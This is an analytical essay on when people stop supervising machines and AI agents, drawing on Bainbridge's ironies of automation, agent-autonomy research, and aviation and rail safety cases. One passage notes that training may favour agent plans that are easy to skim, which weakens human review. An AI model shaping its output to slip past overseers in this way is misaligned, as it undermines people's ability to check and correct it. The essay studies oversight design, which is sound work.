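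Suppose the intruders switch to a new method, and the program recognises only 40% of their break-ins. The analyst is cheaper again, even though half of their responses still arrive too late. This assumes that the analyst understands an unfamiliar attack as quickly as a familiar one, which is generous to the analyst. If the unfamiliar method raised their average time to 80 seconds, their hit rate would fall to 15% and their cost would rise to £429,000, making the program cheaper.

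In the ten-second case the program is still poor, but the analyst almost never responds in time. Having the analyst costs slightly more than having nobody, because the ten break-ins would cost £500,000 anyway and the analyst also locks innocent accounts. The fast-first view is right about unpredictability here, because beyond a certain speed even a bad machine does better than a good person.

Between the extremes, speed favours the machine, and unpredictability favours the person if it hurts the machine's judgement more than the person's. A single dynamism score can therefore mislead. INSYTE omits predictability, so it could give both one-minute cases the same level, although the better choice is different in each. Combining speed and unpredictability in one number, as organisation theorists have done, would not help. That number would rise with each row down the table, while the better choice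 would alternate between the analyst and the program, starting with the analyst.

### Bainbridge's objection

The test treats the hit rates as fixed, but giving a job to a machine changes how well people can do it. Bainbridge called this kind of effect an irony of automation. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to an operator, who does little during normal running but has to take over when something unusual goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than average, but physical skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom need it. In the login example, if lack of practice slowed the analyst from 60 seconds to 80, the share of responses inside a 90-second window would fall from 93% to 69%.

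Asking the operator only to monitor the machine doesn't solve the problem. People watching for rare events soon lose concentration, as Mackworth's volunteers did. A computer may also weigh too much information too quickly for anyone to check its decisions in real time. If the company installed it because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no good basis for overruling it. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

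Bainbridge also worried that early automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. *Ironies of Automation* argues mostly from earlier studies and examples, but *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three domains and found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

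Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the objection to AI agents, which produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. Users who approve one request after another stop reading closely. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success, training may favour plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken review further. The evidence that "oversight degrades the overseer" is still thin for agents in particular. Some of it comes from developers' own reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing, which is quite unlike supervising an agent. However, the mechanism is the one Bainbridge described.

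Several of their remedies slow the decision down. A reviewer might write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change their mind. These steps could help with a code change that can wait an hour, but not with a decision that must be made in ten seconds. Regular practice without the AI suits fast settings better because it takes no time away from the decision itself. Bainbridge also recommended frequent practice on realistic simulators, and observed that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training because their operators rarely intervene.

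### Safe states

The best reply to Bainbridge is that engineers can give the machine a safe state, a condition it can drop into where waiting for a person does little harm, instead of relying on a last-second rescue. Bainbridge also recommended that systems shut down automatically where doing so is simple and inexpensive. The person can then spend an hour finding the fault rather than having to act within the original time window.

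In the login example, locking the account is a safe state. A rule that locked all 1,000 flagged accounts until somebody checked them would stop every break-in, but it would wrongly lock 990 accounts at a cost of £198,000. In both cases with new attacks, that costs less than using either the analyst or the program. The rule doesn't have to recognise unfamiliar methods, so it suits a setting that is both fast and unpredictable, as long as the company still flags the logins.

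The rule works only because a needless lock costs little. If the accounts belonged to doctors who needed patients' records during operations, and each needless lock cost £1,000, the rule would cost £990,000, nearly twice as much as letting every break-in succeed. There is therefore no safe state when stopping is itself very harmful, or when the process needs continuous control, as an aircraft in the air does. In Inagaki's take-off problem, the safe state is a halt on the runway, but once the aircraft passes the speed V1, the pilot can no longer count on stopping before the runway ends.

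Stopping an AI agent also does not undo irreversible harm it has already caused. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes an agent asking about an irreversible action after taking it as notification rather than control. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail when agents act in novel situations or take irreversible actions. Pausing the agent before such an action would help, but only if the task can wait.

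For processes that cannot shut down, Bainbridge's recommended response to a failure depended on the time available. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, an operator may have time to work out what is happening and intervene by hand. If there is less time, well-practised responses may give the operator more. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, the process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the process.

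## The case that consequences and checkability matter more than dynamism

Bainbridge recommended different remedies for a failing process depending on its speed, but the advice not to build the process depended on how bad a failure would be. A third view of where people stop watching also emphasizes consequences. It holds that machines act alone first where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice and reverse, however quickly the setting changes. On this view, calm settings appear to lose their supervisors first only because mistakes there often have these qualities.

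### What a mistake costs when nobody is watching

Suppose the agent that processes 200 invoices a day pays the wrong amount on 1 in 2,000 of them, or one every ten days. An automatic check after payment notices some of these mistakes. Recalling a wrong payment costs £50, and failing to recall it costs £5,000. A reviewer who would stop every wrong payment in advance costs £150 a day. The owner saves money by withdrawing the reviewer if the following comes to less than £150:

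daily cost = mistakes per day × (share recalled × £50 + share not recalled × £5,000)

Wrong payments cost about £30 a day if the owner recalls 95% of them, so the reviewer isn't worth the wage. They cost about £250 if the check is poor and the owner recalls only half, and £500 if the bank never allows recalls, however good the check is. The agent makes the same number of mistakes in all three cases. Dynamism is not in the formula, although it may affect the numbers that go into it.

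Early commercial use of AI fits this view. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, observe that the first widely adopted systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) likewise says that efficiency gains are greatest where software does the checking, above all in programming.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models how much human effort a job needs, depending on how novel it is and how easily software can check the result. For a 100-hour job, routine work that software can't check needs 20 hours of human effort, compared with 15 for novel work that it can check. These figures assume that human review takes a fifth of the job's time, that 30% of a novel job is new, and that an agent with a good test can handle half of the new part by correcting itself. With a weaker agent, the order would reverse.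 The paper concludes that checkability changes only how steeply human effort rises with the size of a job. But its formulas give checkability a larger role in routine work, where human effort stays roughly constant as jobs grow if software can check the result, and rises if it can't.

### Permission to act alone

The owner of the invoice agent chooses whether to withdraw the reviewer. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is such a design decision, separate from an agent's capability and environment. They define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. The user can be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. For example, they describe one research agent under all five user roles, with the same model, tools and environment. A collaborator can edit the agent's plan and take over steps,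 an approver mostly supplies passwords and confirms important actions, and an observer can only read the logs or switch the agent off.

A defender of the fast-first view would object that a user whose approval always comes too late isn't really an approver. The argument also doesn't settle which arrangement developers will choose. The paper bases its own suggestions largely on consequences, recommending the operator role for high-stakes work and the approver role where there are many low-stakes decisions. It also proposes that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may run, with the certificate lapsing if the agent or its environment changes. In a volatile setting, developers would need to renew the certificate constantly, much as the invoice operator had to keep collecting new results.

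Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, argue that an organisation should not give an agent more autonomy than it is prepared to be held accountable for. They describe two systems at ExxonMobil, where they work. One finds and repairs gaps in a platform that takes in live drilling data. It could do whole repairs alone, but a person supervises it and approves consequential steps, because a bad repair can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year, and it may only advise. The company can compare repaired data with the true values and reverse a bad repair, but it has no independent way to verify the advice and can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

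The system that handles faster-changing data has more autonomy, contrary to the calm-first view. But the company also rates that system as more capable, which could explain the difference. The repair job may also be calmer than it sounds, because a gap in yesterday's data stays the same until somebody fills it.

Official advice also emphasises consequences. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The report recommends that humans make decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Developers can then relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. Dynamism is not among these criteria, although it affects how long the evidence of reliability stays valid.

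The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, also recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, recommends approval "where the cost of error is high" (quoted in the news site Cybersecurity Dive). These are recommendations about where people should keep control, so they are weaker evidence than a record of where people have kept it.

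### Reversibility as a property of the action

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, which depends on how the tool works and what a rollback requires. A manager's approval, for example, does not make a payment easier to recall. Designers can change how reversible an action is, for instance by having the agent write a draft that becomes official only after a separate step.

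One of their examples is an agent that sorts a public body's incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. The designers considered having an expert confirm every email, but dropped this step once they expected few enough items to be misdirected. They kept expert review for cases where the software had low confidence, and recipients could also correct mistakes. In this real case, oversight was relaxed where errors did little harm and were easy to notice. But the work was also repetitive, so the example fits the view that oversight can be relaxed first in calm environments too.

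*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes. Some change nothing, such as reading a file. The agent can undo others exactly, such as creating a file. It can only compensate for a third class, such as booking a ticket that it can cancel for a fee. The rest are irreversible, such as settling a payment. The paper proves that if the user changes their mind and an earlier action conflicts with the new request, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensating for that action, or fully meet the request if the action was irreversible. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so the difficult part is classifying real actions.

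Reversibility is also hard to measure, which is a problem for people who want to replace dynamism with it as a predictor. Researchers classify even emails differently. Zhai and colleagues say that the sender can compensate by sending a correction, while Safin and Balta rate the public body's emails as reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, count a message meant for outsiders as irreversible, since deleting it does not make its readers forget it. They drafted ratings on a five-level scale for 536 tools that agents use, and suggested how much autonomy to allow at each level. For example, an agent may take a fully restorable action and then notify someone, but should never take an irreversible one on its own authority. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools again with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched the drafts, and 67 were less favourable.

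### Liability, wages and public acceptance

On an institutional version of the consequences view, when people stop watching an agent depends on who pays for its mistakes and who has to agree to the change. Suppose the invoice owner recovers only half of the wrong payments and is legally liable for only a fifth of the loss on the rest. Mistakes then cost the owner about £50 a day instead of £250, so the owner saves money by withdrawing a reviewer who costs £150 a day. A fully liable owner would keep the reviewer, unless the reviewer's wage rose to £300 a day. Liability and wages can therefore change the decision even when the agent and its setting stay the same.

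Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards using agents whose work nobody can afford to verify, because the companies keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. Machines could then gain autonomy early in the places where their mistakes are hardest to find, which is a problem for checkability as a predictor. Catalini and colleagues also expect a growing business in insuring the results of agents' work, which would give somebody a financial reason to check it.

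Law and public opinion can delay autonomy even where it would save money. Safin and Balta point out that data protection law, the EU's AI Act and internal policies reserve some decisions for people. They also cite Diebel and colleagues (2025), who found that people consider decisions fully delegated to AI less fair than decisions in which a person takes part.

Unions can protect a job long after a machine could do it, although a strike may also lead an employer to automate. Push-button lifts were on sale decades before most office buildings stopped employing attendants, and in 1945 New York still had enough lift operators for a strike to disrupt much of the city's business. A lift's surroundings change little and its mistakes are mostly easy to notice and correct, so neither explains why the attendants stayed so long.

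It is easy to credit institutions in hindsight for almost any date at which oversight was relaxed, so this explanation also needs a testable prediction. If it is right, changes in oversight should follow new laws, labour agreements or changes in wages, and supervision of technically similar tasks should end at different times in different countries.

### Why a code repository cannot settle the question

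A code repository is stable, its changes can be reversed, and its code can be checked with automated tests that can find many mistakes within minutes. Programmers gave agents autonomy in repositories early, and Claude Code's automatic checks now replace some human approvals, but any of these three qualities could be the reason. The Australian Cyber Security Centre combines similar qualities when it says that agents can automate "repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks".

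Telling the explanations apart requires tasks that are high on one of these qualities and low on another. The table gives the simplest form of each view's prediction for tasks that are equally easy to check.

| Task | Calm-first view | Fast-first view | Consequences view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and reversible | Early autonomy | People keep control | Early autonomy |
| Calm but irreversible | Early autonomy | People keep control | People keep control |
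| Fast but reversible | People keep control | Early autonomy | Early autonomy |
| Fast and irreversible | People keep control | Early autonomy | People keep control |

Tasks that are calm but irreversible, or fast but reversible, can distinguish the consequences view from the calm-first view. Changes to a repository cannot, because most are both calm and reversible. Choosing equipment for an oil well is calm but irreversible, and ExxonMobil left it to its engineers. Filtering spam is fast but reversible, because a user can retrieve a message from the junk folder, and filters work without anyone approving each decision. Both examples favour the consequences view over the calm-first view, but neither distinguishes it from the fast-first view. The repository does, because nothing there moved too fast for people. The automatic mode of the Aegis ship-defence system favours the fast-first view,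 because firing a weapon is both fast and irreversible.

Even within a repository, some actions are easier to reverse than others. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, points out that software can undo changes an agent makes on its own machine but cannot recall changes the agent has sent to a shared server.

### When the chance to undo expires

A defender of dynamism can reply that change can itself make an action irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then made a later edit on behalf of someone else. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the later edit in all eight trials. A method that merged the versions preserved the later edit when it was in a separate paragraph. When both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. In a similar test, the agent created a database table and someone else added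 a row. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the new row. These staged tests show that later changes can spoil an undo, but not how often this happens in practice.

The same thing can happen to a wrong payment. Suppose the owner can recall it only until the supplier moves the money, which happens at a random time, after ten days on average. The automatic check takes a day, and about 90% of the wrong payments are still recoverable by then. The daily cost of mistakes rises from £30 to about £75, still less than the reviewer's wage. If suppliers move the money after one day on average, only 37% are still recoverable and the cost rises to about £330, so the owner should keep the reviewer. Speeding up the check to one hour would reduce the cost to about £50. The decision therefore depends on how fast the setting changes compared with how fast the check works.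 This is the time-window condition again, except that software may be doing the checking.

Checkability can also depend on a stable environment. *Research with AI Agents* gives the example of a laboratory analyser, which technicians validate against reference standards and then use without rechecking every result. This works only if the task stays fixed and the validation data represent it.

Dynamism therefore makes mistakes harder to undo, and a comparison limited to equally reversible tasks would miss that part of its effect. But much irreversibility has nothing to do with the pace of change. For example, a secret sent to the wrong person stays disclosed even in an office where little changes.

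### What the three views predict

The following predictions are about which tasks machines take over first and which stay with people longest. They come from the views themselves rather than from the history of each industry. Where two views lead to the same prediction, the history gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

| | Calm-first view | Fast-first view | Consequences view |
|---|---|---|---|
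| **Aviation** | Pilots stop watching the cruise before they stop watching take-off and landing | Machines first take over emergencies that leave only seconds to act, while pilots keep decisions that can wait | Machines first take over tasks that instruments can check and pilots can correct, such as holding altitude |
| **Rail** | Trains first run without drivers on lines closed off from people and road traffic | Machines first take over braking when a driver would react too late, while people keep route planning | Machines may stop a train before they may send one forward, because a needless stop does less harm |
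| **Trading** | People keep approving trades longest in volatile markets | Machines first take over decisions about prices that change in seconds, while people keep long-term investments | Machines first make small trades with strict loss limits, in slow and fast markets alike |
| **Industrial control** | Machines first take over steady running, and later start-up and faults | Machines first take over rapid adjustments and emergency shutdowns, while operators keep slower decisions | Machines first take over steps with a measurable result and a cheap correction, while people keep irreversible ones |

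## Aviation: whether autonomy follows the calm or the urgent parts of a flight

A long flight has hours when little changes and a few minutes when a lot does. The same crew, airline and regulator are responsible for both, so a flight is a good case for studying whether machines took over the calm or the urgent part first.

Machines have the most autonomy in emergencies that leave a pilot only seconds to act. But regulators have let airline pilots relax their oversight only during the cruise, when there is normally plenty of time to respond.

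| Task | In service | Time window | Predictability | Who has authority | What the runway or airspace supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding height and heading in the cruise | 1930s | Usually minutes | High, with rare surprises | The autopilot flies, and pilots can disconnect it | Controllers who keep other aircraft away |
| Landing in fog | 1965 | Seconds near the ground | High within wind limits | The autopilot lands, and pilots can break off the landing | Radio beams, and a clear area around their antennas |
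| Avoiding another aircraft | Compulsory in larger US airliners since the end of 1993 | 15 to 35 seconds | Fair, if both crews comply | The computer chooses the manoeuvre, and pilots must fly it | A working transponder in the other aircraft |
| Avoiding the ground in a fighter | 2014 | A few seconds at most | High, because the ground stays put | The computer acts, and the pilot can override it | Nothing on the ground, only a stored map |
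| Landing when the pilot can't fly | 2020 | Minutes | Mixed | The computer does everything, and a pilot can switch it off | A long enough runway with a satellite-guided approach, and controllers who clear the traffic |
| Raising the nose at take-off | Certified in Brazil in 2026 | A few seconds | High while everything works | The computer raises the nose, and pilots steer along the runway | Enough runway for the system's largest expected error |

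The dates are weak evidence by themselves because they partly reflect when the technology became available. A gyroscope is enough to hold an aircraft level, but a computer can't steer clear of a mountain without an accurate position and a digital map.

### Cruise and landing in fog

An autopilot senses when the aircraft drifts from its altitude or heading and moves the controls to bring it back. Pilots can see the result on their instruments and usually have minutes to correct an error. Both the calm-first view and the consequences view therefore predict that machines would take over this task early. The fast-first view doesn't, since a pilot can easily react in time to hold altitude by hand and wants the autopilot mainly because doing so for hours is tiring.

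Automatic landing came about three decades later, in June 1965, when a British Trident made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers. An aircraft landing automatically follows two radio beams from the runway, one marking the centreline and the other the angle of descent, and uses its height above the ground to determine when to raise its nose. In the densest fog, the pilots may not see the runway before the wheels touch it. Controllers leave wider gaps between arrivals and keep vehicles away from the antennas, because a lorry in the wrong place can bend the beams.

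The early automation of touchdown gives little support to the fast-first view, even though a touchdown leaves only seconds to correct a mistake. Pilots had landed by hand for decades, and they still make most landings that way. Airlines wanted automatic landing because pilots can't see in fog, as FlightGlobal reports from Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft manufacturer, a reason that isn't part of any of the three views. Fog tends to form in light winds, so the air is often at its calmest when pilots can see least. Until the wheels touch, the aircraft can climb away and try again, so a bad approach is reversible. The case therefore fits the calm-first and consequences views about equally well.

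### Emergencies that leave only seconds

The traffic collision avoidance system, TCAS, sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their replies to estimate how soon each will be closest. If two aircraft are about to pass too near each other, it directs one crew to climb and the other to descend. Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within about five seconds, without first working out whether the computer is right. This rule removes most of the understanding time in the time-window condition. Sheridan and Verplank's ladder has no rung where the computer decides and the person carries out the decision.

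Two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002 after the crew of one, a Tupolev, received conflicting instructions. The TCAS instruction was to climb, but a controller told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The other aircraft also descended, following its own TCAS instruction, and all 71 people on board both aircraft died. Germany's accident investigators found that international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The rules now clearly require crews to follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise.

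Airbus went further in 2009, when it certified an autopilot on the A380 that can fly the collision-avoidance manoeuvre itself. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, research for the EU's aviation regulator, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assume that any airliner allowed to cruise with one pilot would have this function. They also warn that an unexpected manoeuvre may startle a lone pilot and interrupt their work. Of all the systems in an airliner, collision avoidance most clearly supports the view that autonomy comes first in urgent situations, because the computer's instructions take priority over the decisions of both the crew and the controller. This priority is easier to accept because a needless climb of a few hundred feet does little harm.

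Fighter pilots have even less time to avoid the ground. DefenceTalk reports that between 1992 and 2004, the US Air Force had 34 accidents in which a working F-16 flew into the ground, killing 24 people. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such accidents cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths but only 26% of aircraft losses. Some pilots are concentrating on something else, and others have blacked out in a hard turn.

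The Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, the system prompts the pilot, takes control if the pilot doesn't respond, and then hands control back. The pilot can override it, but *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored Defense One article, says the manoeuvre needs no action from the pilot. The engineers designed the system to wait until almost the last moment so that it would not interfere with pilots flying low on purpose.

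The US Air Force Research Laboratory helped develop the system, and its undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Nobody can be certain that every one of those pilots would have crashed without it, but some cases leave little doubt. In one, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, an F-16 pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, and the aircraft rolled upright by itself.

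The fast-first view would predict Auto GCAS. Airliners can also fly into the ground, but their terrain systems typically give the crew half a minute or more of warning and leave the pull-up to them. The comparison is imperfect because an air force may accept automation that a civil regulator would not. Terrain is also predictable, so a calm-first view based on predictability rather than speed would also allow Auto GCAS.

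### Landing without a pilot

Garmin Autoland, which US regulators first certified in 2020, can land a small aircraft if the pilot can't. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. It chooses an airport, broadcasts the plan by radio, flies to the runway, lands and stops the engine.

Autoland's first use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, near Denver. A twin-engined Beechcraft King Air B200 lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet, and Autoland activated itself and landed the aircraft safely. King Air Magazine reports that a workshop had fitted the system to the 1984 aircraft only that February. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). But two pilots were on board, both conscious, and heise online's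 *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that they put on oxygen masks and left the system engaged. FLYING Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that they preferred to monitor it because flying conditions were complex.

The landing therefore shows that Autoland can do the whole job in a real emergency, although it was supervised. The situation was also not especially fast-moving, since a descent from 23,000 feet takes many minutes. Regulators allow Autoland to act alone because otherwise nobody may be flying the aircraft, and by Sheridan and Parasuraman's test even a mediocre machine would be better than that. This supports the consequences view, but with an exception for irreversible tasks, which can still go to a machine if doing nothing would be fatal.

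### Why take-off and disrupted approaches stayed with pilots

On 30 November 2026, Embraer announced that Brazil's aviation agency, ANAC, had certified an automatic take-off system, 61 years after the Trident's automatic landing. The E195-E2 will be the first airliner to have it. Airbus had made automatic take-offs in December 2019, but only with a test A350.

Take-off took longer to automate, partly because automating it brought less benefit. In fog that prevents a manual landing, a pilot may still see enough of the centreline to take off. Another reason, according to FlightGlobal, is that the change from rolling to flying is complex to model. A landing aircraft can also usually climb away if something goes wrong, whereas one taking off can't count on stopping once it has passed V1.

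Embraer had a financial reason to automate take-off anyway. According to Airways Magazine's *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff*, the company says raising the nose more consistently lets airlines carry more payload from short runways. The system engages when the pilots push the thrust levers to the take-off position. The pilots keep the aircraft on the centreline, with some automatic rudder help, while the system raises the nose and controls the initial climb.

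Regulators had to rewrite their rules for automatic take-off. Existing standards are written for a pilot who raises the nose at a set speed (Charpentreau, 2026, *Embraer E195-E2 first certified for automatic takeoff*), and they allow for differences between pilots. The special condition that Brazil's ANAC issued in September 2026 allows instead for the system's own errors. The take-off must still fit within the distance in the flight manual if an engine fails and the system raises the nose with the largest speed error its makers expect. The FAA proposed similar conditions in October (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*), but Brazil's approval does not authorise the system in the United States.

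Embraer's automatic take-off system raises the nose, which is a regular movement, but the crew still decide whether to stop. This fits poorly with the fast-first view, which predicts that a computer would first take over the choice between stopping and continuing after an engine failure, as Inagaki's model recommends close to V1. The calm-first and consequences views can both explain Embraer's choice, because raising the nose is regular and also has a measurable result.

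Pilots also still handle disrupted approaches, such as when a storm reaches the runway first, the wind shifts, or the aircraft ahead is slow to clear the runway. Automatic landing has strict limits in such conditions. On the Airbus A320, for instance, it is limited to a crosswind of 20 knots, while test pilots have landed the aircraft by hand in 33 knots with gusts of 38. The crew may also have to negotiate with controllers, estimate their remaining fuel and choose another airport. The calm-first view explains why machines didn't take over these decisions, which involve unpredictable changes. The fast-first view is also consistent with this, because the crew has minutes to act and a person can still be useful in that time.

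### Two kinds of sensor failure

Air France flight 447 was cruising over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, with the captain resting and two co-pilots at the controls, when its airspeed readings became inconsistent. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 final report that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the co-pilots had to fly by hand.

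They could have kept the aircraft safe by holding its usual pitch and power until the readings recovered, less than a minute later. Instead, the pilot flying raised the nose, and within about a minute the aircraft was stalling: its wings no longer produced enough lift. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Less than three minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA found that the failure had completely surprised the crew, that they had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speeds, and that they probably never understood they were stalling.

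The accident is a severe example of Bainbridge's objection. It also shows why a calm record can be misleading, because the aircraft had three sets of probes but ice affected them together, so they did not fail independently. However, the handover itself was dangerous, and a machine that held pitch and power steady for one minute would probably have done better than the crew, so the accident is not simply an argument for keeping people in charge.

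In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the automation kept acting on false sensor readings. A function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that MCAS relied on only one such sensor, and that on Lion Air flight 610 the sensor was wrongly calibrated. The captain kept raising the nose, and MCAS pushed it down again more than 20 times. The crash in October 2018 killed 189 people. In March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the crash killed 157 people.

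Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted activation within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this response without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Boeing had underestimated the understanding time in the time-window condition.

MCAS is a reason to be cautious about the fast-first view, because the system itself was partly responsible for how little time the pilots had. The accidents support making checkability a condition for autonomy, but they don't show that Boeing and the FAA had applied that condition. The aircraft already had a second sensor, so comparing the two could have exposed the false reading. The revised software, which the FAA approved in November 2020, makes this comparison, acts only once for each high reading, and can't push the nose down more than the pilots can counteract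 by pulling back.

### Why two pilots remain

The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, requires two pilots at the controls of all turbojet airliners and of any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. It also permits "controlled rest", which Rutten and colleagues describe as one of the two pilots sleeping in their seat for up to 45 minutes, then taking 20 minutes to recover before resuming control. Longer flights may carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest in turns. Airlines use these arrangements during cruise and not on approach, which is the best evidence in aviation for the view that oversight can be relaxed first in the calm parts of a flight.

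Aircraft manufacturers wanted to extend this to "extended minimum-crew operations", or eMCO, in which one pilot flies alone for much longer while the other sleeps. The autopilot would have to be on, with no serious faults and no foreseeable trouble from weather or airspace, so eMCO would be limited to the calmest parts of the cruise. Full single-pilot flights might come later.

EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots. They combined literature reviews, interviews and a survey with two simulator experiments. One used an A320 simulator to examine fatigue, boredom and grogginess after sleep. The other, which EASA dates to September 2024, used an A350 simulator in Munich to test normal flight and system failures. In the tested arrangement, one pilot was away from the cockpit for 150 minutes, including time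 to wake up and receive a briefing.

The lone pilots' workload was mostly comfortable, but they were bored, and 80% of the crews in the A320 experiment reported high fatigue. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. In the A350 experiment, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport, and the mistake was discovered only after the second pilot returned. Pilots who called their colleague back early had a lower workload than those who waited.

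More encouragingly, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one. However, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the test is weak evidence of how crews would handle a fire that woke the pilot. The test also had few participants.

The biggest difficulty was replacing what the second pilot does. In an older simulation, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice a pilot's subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect all forms of incapacitation, and a cabin crew member looking in every 15 minutes might notice too late. They also found no adequate replacement for one pilot checking the other's decisions. A pilot woken in an emergency may think poorly for up to 35 minutes, while flight 447 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected. If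 the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up and put on a mask.

Rutten and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that researchers could not currently demonstrate that eMCO is as safe as current operations. This does not show that eMCO is more dangerous, especially since the manufacturers had not given them details of some planned systems. But the regulator will not relax the rule without evidence of equal safety, so the lack of evidence is enough to keep the second pilot. Cruise was the first candidate for a single pilot because it is calm, but the change was held back because nothing replaced the other pilot's checks. This obstacle supports the consequences view.

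EASA had already moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the research, it made reduced crews part of its work on "smart cockpits". According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, it wants systems for managing workload, monitoring the pilot's health and detecting security threats before it reconsiders the rules. The pilots' union ALPA opposes reduced crews and expects pressure for them to continue (*RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck*, 2025).

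In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reversed an earlier relaxation when it withdrew an exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. The exemption was 40 years old, and its withdrawal affected about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the exemption's conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). If noncompliance was the main reason, the case supports the institutional version of the consequences view, because the FAA changed the rule in response to pilots' conduct while the flying stayed much the same. Industry groups have asked the FAA to release the data behind its decision (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*).

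## Rail signalling: whether a setting must be calm or can be made calm

Pilots can't control the wind, but a railway company controls much of what happens on its tracks. It can fence people out, keep trains apart and block most movements that could make them collide. Railways therefore show whether machines need a setting that is already calm or whether engineers can make one calm enough.

Railways first did this for the sake of human drivers, who often can't stop within the distance they can see. A train travelling at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 0.7 metres per second squared, that is about 90 metres at 40 km/h, 200 metres at 60 km/h and 1.4 kilometres at 160 km/h. A driver who comes round a bend at 160 km/h and sees a stopped train will probably not have time to avoid hitting it, so the railway has to make sure in advance that the line is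 clear.

### Blocks, detection, interlocking and train protection

Signalling divides the line into blocks and allows only one train into each at a time. This works only if somebody knows that the previous train has completely left. ATSB's *Ore train collision near Cloncurry final report* (2026), from Australia's transport accident investigators, describes a freight train in Queensland that was pulling off the main track to let another pass. It stopped more than 300 metres too early, and the other train hit its rear wagons.

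Train detection is meant to prevent this. On many railways a weak current runs through the rails of each block, and a train's wheels short-circuit it. A power failure also stops the current, so the block appears occupied and trains wait. This system nearly always fails safely, but in June 2009 a faulty circuit in Washington, D.C., did not detect a stopped train. The automatic controls drove another train towards it. The operator in the cab applied the emergency brake too late, and nine people died.

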